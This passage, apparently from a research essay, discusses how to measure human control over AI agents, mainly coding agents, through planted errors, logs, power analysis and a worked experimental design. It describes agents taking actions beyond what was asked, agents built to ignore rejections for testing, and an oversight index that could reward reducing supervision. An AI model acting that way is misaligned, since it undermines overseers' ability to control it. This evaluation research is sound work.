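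Fixing a planted defect is the most convincing of these measures, but the score partly reflects programming skill, since beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. That is reasonable if ability is part of control, but comparing team designs then requires equally skilled people in each design. The rate also depends on which defects the researchers planted. Participants would have looked like competent supervisors with six defects like the one in the charges task, but helpless with six like the one in the class-times task.

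The study also reports no false-alarm rate for the correct programs, so we can't separate the ability to detect defects from willingness to intervene. Participants may have improved in the second round because they had become better at finding defects, or because they had become more suspicious. One participant said they suspected "a trap in the questions" after failing a task in the first round.

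Planted errors can make people more vigilant. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a program that had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. But if vigilance fades that quickly, a test with many errors close together would overestimate how well people supervise an agent that rarely fails.

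## Trading the criteria off when designing an evaluation

Planted errors, questionnaires, logs and interviews each capture something the others miss, but few evaluators have the resources to use all of them with enough people to detect small differences. Software companies face this problem now, because many developers work with *coding agents*, AI systems that independently write code, run commands and change files. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a developer survey from April 2026 in which 59% of respondents used AI agents. How much control these developers have depends largely on what they check and what they can stop.

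### Feasibility against sensitivity

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many participants. Recruiting that many is hard when the participants have to be experts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers about how they supervise coding agents, and 12 of them worked at the researchers' own company. The researchers had not planned to rely so heavily on colleagues, but confidentiality agreements and competition made developers at other firms reluctant to take part.

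Open online calls reach more people but bring in careless answers. Wu, Wermke and colleagues received 583 responses to their survey and kept 203. They discarded 251 because the respondents had finished implausibly fast. Social media and referrals produced 124 usable responses out of 492, while Prolific, a paid research panel, produced 79 out of 91. Keeping all 583 would have enlarged the sample but could have made the survey less sensitive.

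A small study can fail to show whether a change helps or harms oversight. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve employees of a technology firm judged whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. They used either the usual record of the agent's steps or a new display that also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They were right in 73% of cases with the usual record and 77% with the new display, an effect size of 0.18. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, ran from −0.52 to 0.94, so the new display might have improved accuracy a lot or reduced it. The researchers acknowledge that the study had little power. If each person's two scores correlate at 0.5, detecting a true effect of 0.18 with 80% power takes about 245 people.

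### Feasibility against coverage

Every added measure takes somebody's time, often time that would otherwise go to the task. In a three-hour session, a developer might complete 12 programming tasks of 12 minutes each under two team designs. If the evaluator also wants to measure understanding and pauses the task three times under each design for two minutes of questions, the pauses take 12 minutes, so the developer completes one fewer task. The evaluation then covers one more aspect of control but has fewer decisions to score. The questions might also make the developer more attentive, which the evaluator could wrongly attribute to the team design.

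Even questionnaires can lose detail when they are made easier to answer. In a pilot of their survey, Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked about autonomy by describing five roles a user can have, from operator to observer. Participants found the options slow and difficult to interpret, so the researchers replaced them with a simple scale from close supervision to independent work. The new question was quicker to answer but no longer recorded which role people had.

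### Sensitivity against coverage

With a Bonferroni correction, each added measure makes the threshold stricter for all the others, so every test needs more people. For a paired comparison with 80% power, the approximate number is

n = ((z + 0.84) / d)²,

where d is the effect size and z is the point on the normal curve that corresponds to the corrected threshold. The next table applies the formula to a true difference of d = 0.5.

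| Number of measures | Threshold for each test | z | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.96 | 31 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 2.24 | 38 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 2.39 | 42 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 2.58 | 47 |

The exact calculation adds about three people to each row. If the evaluator can recruit only 36, the chance of detecting this difference on any given measure falls from 83% with one measure to 61% with five.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, lost a result to such a correction. In this experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the day's goals. The other seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants worked under one of three designs:

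- *individual approval*: they allowed or denied every action
- *AI screening*: a language model let some actions through and passed the rest to them
- *standing rules*: before the day began, they chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

People with individual approval blocked 60% of the unnecessary actions, compared with 54% for those with AI screening and 40% for those with standing rules. After statistical adjustment, the rate with standing rules was 20 percentage points lower than with individual approval and 14.5 points lower than with AI screening. Only the 20-point difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

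The simplest way to avoid correcting for multiple comparisons is to name one *primary measure* in advance and base the decision on it. The other measures help explain the result, but nobody claims a difference based on one of them alone. Correction is also unnecessary when a design has to pass every test to win, because a single false positive is then not enough. But passing every test is harder, so the evaluator is more likely to miss a design that really is better.

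### Realistic choices against identical conditions

Van den Bosch and colleagues wanted a natural task, in which each decision affects the next, but concede that this conflicted with keeping conditions equal across participants. The three criteria do not cover this conflict. Each patient could be sent to one of three destinations, so even if everyone had taken the first three patients in the same order, there would have been 3³ = 27 possible histories, more than the number of participants. By the fourth patient, two people with equal control might score differently because they faced different situations.

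Yan avoided this by using a fixed script, so everyone saw the same 18 actions regardless of what they had allowed or denied before. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues likewise used recordings of finished agent runs to compare displays. Both designs make scores comparable but leave out part of control, because participants could not redirect the agent and see it respond.

In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 people worked with the same agent live. Several changed their goals as they worked, for example by adding dishes to an order after seeing the menu. One was satisfied with five of the six recipes the task required. The researchers had to adjust the standard for a correct result to each person's changes. A fixed script makes this unnecessary, but it would also remove the changes that an evaluator needs to observe when testing whether people can steer an agent.

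A reasonable compromise is to let decisions have consequences within a task but start every task from the same prepared state. Differences between participants' situations can then build up for at most 12 minutes. This suits programming, where software can restore a project in seconds. It would suit the triage task less well, because saving beds for later patients is part of the skill.

### What logs record and what they miss

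Coding agents automatically record approvals, interruptions and times, so logging a thousand more sessions takes almost no extra work. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, analysed about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people. An expert who spent ten minutes reviewing each session would need about 67,000 hours.

Approvals are the easiest to count but the hardest to interpret. By default, Claude Code asks permission before it runs commands or changes files, but according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users eventually stop paying close attention to what they approve. Even among developers who told Wu, Wermke and colleagues that they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code, so an evaluation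 has to measure code review and action approval separately.

When people approve a plan for the whole task, their approval also does not show how carefully they read it. *Waypoint* (2026) cites a company's use of HULA, a tool that requires engineers to approve a coding plan before the agent starts. The engineers approved 82% of the plans.

Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent proceed automatically more often, yet also interrupt it more often. Their control would therefore appear to fall if measured only by approvals and to rise if measured only by interruptions.

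Inspection time is ambiguous too. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said they skip the reasoning an agent displays or give up on it because there is too much, so the text may be on screen for minutes without anyone reading it. Less time may not mean greater efficiency either. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people were slightly faster and more confident with the new display, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the usual record.

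Some supervision never appears in a log of the agent's work. Dhanorkar and colleagues found four forms of supervision: setting limits before the agent receives a task, planning with it, watching it work and reviewing the result. A log that starts with the agent's first action misses the limits and the planning. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes developers who have other agents review the code first and examine only what remains, so a log with little human activity may reflect well-organised supervision or none at all. A log also does not show whether developers understand the project. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) argues that they need this understanding to know when to intervene, and that checking an agent's outputs does not necessarily reveal how a change fits into the rest of the code.

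Yan's experiment shows how logs and questionnaires together can give a misleading picture of human control. People with standing rules had to answer 10.9 requests on average, compared with 18 under individual approval, and participants reported high control in all three designs. These results make standing rules seem to save effort with no drawback because they leave out how often people approved unnecessary actions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unnecessary actions they were asked about. Of the 148 unnecessary actions that went ahead under standing rules, a human had approved 133.

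Not all of these approvals were failures of control. All 31 people with standing rules who had to decide whether the assistant should phone the airport to confirm a flight said yes, and some may have wanted the call. An evaluator who plants errors should therefore choose ones that participants themselves would reject. Yan also assigned all the later recruits to standing rules to even out the group sizes, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

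### A worked design

Suppose a software company wants to know which of two team designs gives its developers more control over a coding agent. Under *step approval*, the agent asks before every command and file change. Under *milestone approval*, the developer approves a plan, then the agent works alone on a copy of the project, stopping twice to show what it has done. The developer can undo any of this work before it reaches the real project.

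The choice is realistic. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 30.8% of survey respondents reviewed changes step by step. Of the 21 experienced users surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones, and 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review, the most common concern.

The company has 120 hours of developers' time and 40 hours of experts' time. If 36 developers each did 12 tasks and experts spent ten minutes judging each task afterwards, the judging would take 72 hours, well over the 40 available. Planting errors takes less expert time because the experts settle the right answer once, in advance.

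In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe a way to create subtle bugs. They changed documented behaviour in software projects so that all existing tests still passed. For each change, they wrote a new test that the original code passed and the altered code failed, which can later show whether a participant has fixed the bug. After two rounds of review, human reviewers agreed on 468 of 500 such changes, so the company should prepare a few more bugs than it needs.

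The experts prepare 12 bugs of this kind and 12 unauthorised actions, such as deleting a data folder that the task never mentioned. The company uses eight of each and divides its budget as follows.

| Work | Developers' hours | Experts' hours |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare 12 bugs and 12 unauthorised actions | – | 18 |
| Second expert checks all 24 | – | 6 |
| Pilot with 6 developers, 2 hours each | 12 | – |
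| Main experiment with 36 developers, 3 hours each | 108 | – |
| Replay interviews and their analysis | included above | 12 |
| Disputed cases | – | 4 |
| **Total** | **120** | **40** |

Each developer completes six tasks under step approval and six under milestone approval. In each set of six, four tasks each contain one planted bug and one planted unauthorised action, and two contain no planted errors. Half the developers start with step approval and half with milestone approval. Within each of these groups, the company swaps the two sets of tasks between the designs for half the developers. This prevents easier tasks from favouring one design, as easier patients could have in the triage experiment.

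**Primary measure.** The company compares the share of planted errors that developers stop before they reach the real project. This measure depends on understanding, time and authority together, because a developer who lacks any of them will let errors through. If developers stop about half of the eight errors under each design, luck gives the difference between a person's two scores a standard deviation of 25 points. If the designs also suit some people better than others, with a standard deviation of 15 points, the total is

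√(25² + 15²) = 29 points.

With 36 people, the smallest difference the company can detect with 80% power is then about 14 points, or slightly more than one error in eight. Yan's designs differed by up to 20 points, so a difference of this size is plausible. Planting 16 errors under each design would lower the smallest detectable difference to about 11 points, but developers who met an error every few minutes would soon become unusually suspicious.

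A developer who rejected everything would stop every error, so the company also marks 24 necessary steps under each design and counts how many the developer blocks. The design that stops more errors counts as better only if the data also show that it blocks at most 5 percentage points more of these steps. If developers typically block one necessary step in ten, an observed increase of up to about 2 points would meet this requirement. The company has to set the 5-point margin beforehand. Yan had set no margin for the completion of necessary actions, so did not claim that the designs were equivalent.

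**Supporting measures.** The company reports results for bugs and unauthorised actions separately, because one design may work better for bugs and the other for unauthorised actions. If so, the overall share depends on the company's choice to plant equal numbers of each, and the company has to decide which matters more. Logs of approvals, interruptions and inspection time help explain the result. Developers also rate how much control they had over the agent after each set of tasks.

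At the end, each developer spends ten minutes replaying one missed error with an expert. The developer may not have seen it, may have thought it harmless, or may have relied on the tests. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that some developers treat passing tests as a guarantee that code is correct. Relying on tests in this way would let through every bug in this experiment. If this is the usual reason developers miss errors, changing how often the agent asks for approval will not help much.

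In a pilot before the main experiment, six developers use two versions of step approval that clearly differ in how much control they give. In the first, the tests that reveal the bugs run in plain view, a warning marks each unauthorised action, and the agent obeys every rejection. The second has no such tests or warnings, and the agent ignores every second rejection or correction. If developers catch 90% of the errors with the tests and warnings and 50% without them, they will stop 90% in the first version and 25% in the second. Six people are enough to detect a gap of about 35 points, so a working measure should easily show this 65-point gap. If it doesn't, the company can repair the scoring before it uses the other 108 hours. If the developers' ratings of control don't fall in the second version either, the company should drop the rating question.

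The company doesn't measure who chose the agent, how its makers tested it or who answers for its mistakes, because these are the same under both designs. It omits freezes to save time and because they might alert developers to the errors. It also doesn't plant irreversible actions, such as sending a password to an outside server, because it can tell without an experiment that the developer would learn of them too late under milestone approval. It should block these actions under both designs or count them against milestone approval.

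The most serious omission is fatigue. Step approval may work well for an afternoon but badly after six months of daily requests, and a three-hour session is too short to reveal such a decline.

### Choosing, certifying and monitoring

The example evaluation suits a company choosing between two designs. A regulator certifying one of them, or a manager checking whether it still works a year later, needs different evidence.

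| | Choosing a design | Certifying a system | Monitoring it in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Which design gives people more control? | Do people have enough control? | Has their control changed? |
| Most important criterion | sensitivity | coverage | feasibility |
| Main evidence | difference in planted errors stopped | share stopped against a fixed threshold, with evidence on every required aspect | logs from all sessions and occasional planted errors |
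| What the evaluator can omit | aspects that are the same in both designs | nothing that the standard requires | aspects that change only when the system does |

A certification standard might require developers to stop at least 80% of planted errors. If 36 developers are each given eight errors and stop 85% on average, and their true rates vary by 15 points, the lower confidence limit is about 79.5%. The result narrowly fails to demonstrate the required level, although the average is above it. Even if the system passed, an average of 85% could include developers who miss half the errors.

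The certifier also has to check what the comparison could leave out. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. They suggest expanding an agent's permissions only where there is a record of provenance and evidence of limited authority, failure detection, safe recovery and well-calibrated human control. They call this a heuristic, not a certified score. A certifier could use it as a list of topics but would still have to set a test and a threshold for each.

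Monitoring has to require few enough resources to continue indefinitely, which favours logs. But a fall in logged interruptions may mean that the agent has improved, that developers have handed checks to other agents, or that they have stopped paying attention. The last possibility is worth checking for because *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that prolonged use of AI erodes the skills that supervision requires. The paper draws on studies of automation and of other AI systems, as well as early evidence on agents, so how quickly this happens to supervisors of coding agents remains uncertain.

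Occasional planted errors can help distinguish these explanations. If a company has 50 developers and plants one error per developer each week, it gets 200 results every four weeks. That is enough to detect a fall of about 14 percentage points in the share of errors caught from one four-week period to the next, if the errors are equally difficult and the results independent. If a developer missed a planted error, software would have to remove it before it reached customers. At five minutes per error, the check would take about four hours a week across the whole team.

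### When supervision counts as a cost

Some evaluators want agents to need as little supervision as possible. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Avatar Intelligence*, propose an *Agentic Oversight Index* for personal agents that act on a user's behalf:

AOI = U − λP.

U is the value the agent delivers minus its running costs, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. P is the burden of human oversight, and λ is the weight the evaluator gives it. In one possible version, P is the sum of how often people intervene, how long they supervise, how complex their decisions are and how much auditing they do, divided by the burden of doing the task without an agent. P = 1 then means that the task is as much work for the human with the agent as without it.

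An agent that finishes a report in a minute but needs an hour of checking may save its user no time. The index captures this problem, which a score based only on finished tasks would miss. But P counts useful and useless supervision alike, so more oversight always lowers the score when U is held fixed.

Take a developer who checks the agent carefully, with U = 0.7, P = 0.4 and λ = 0.5. The score is

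0.7 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.50.

The developer then starts approving everything without looking. More errors get through, so U falls to 0.6, but P falls to 0.05 and the score rises:

0.6 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.575.

Giving up supervision raises the index whenever the loss in U is smaller than λ times the reduction in P. Here, U could fall by up to 0.175 before the careful developer had the higher index. If nobody notices the errors, the measured value may not fall at all. Harm to other people may not count either, because the index measures value to the user.

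The index also limits the penalty for harm but not the penalty for burden. U cannot fall below −1 however much damage an agent does, so harm can lower the score in this example by at most 1.7 points. P has no upper limit. With λ = 0.5, supervision that takes 3.4 times as much effort as doing the task without the agent lowers the score by the same 1.7 points as the worst possible disaster. Wu, Ma and colleagues left the burden unlimited on purpose, so that an agent that creates enormous amounts of work gets a correspondingly bad score, but they did not do the same for harm.

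They want users to keep control over consequential decisions and to be able to withdraw an agent's authority at any time. But the formula contains no term for either, so an agent that made both harder could score better if this saved its user work. The formula might also favor the standing rules in Yan's experiment. These rules reduced the number of requests, and participants still completed most of the necessary actions, but they blocked fewer unnecessary ones. An evaluator who based P on requests and U on completed actions could still rank the rules above individual approval.

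Requiring a minimum level of control would prevent this. The software company could reject any design under which developers stop fewer than 60% of planted errors, and use the index only to choose among the rest. It could then reward an agent for sparing developers pointless requests without also rewarding it for getting them to stop checking.
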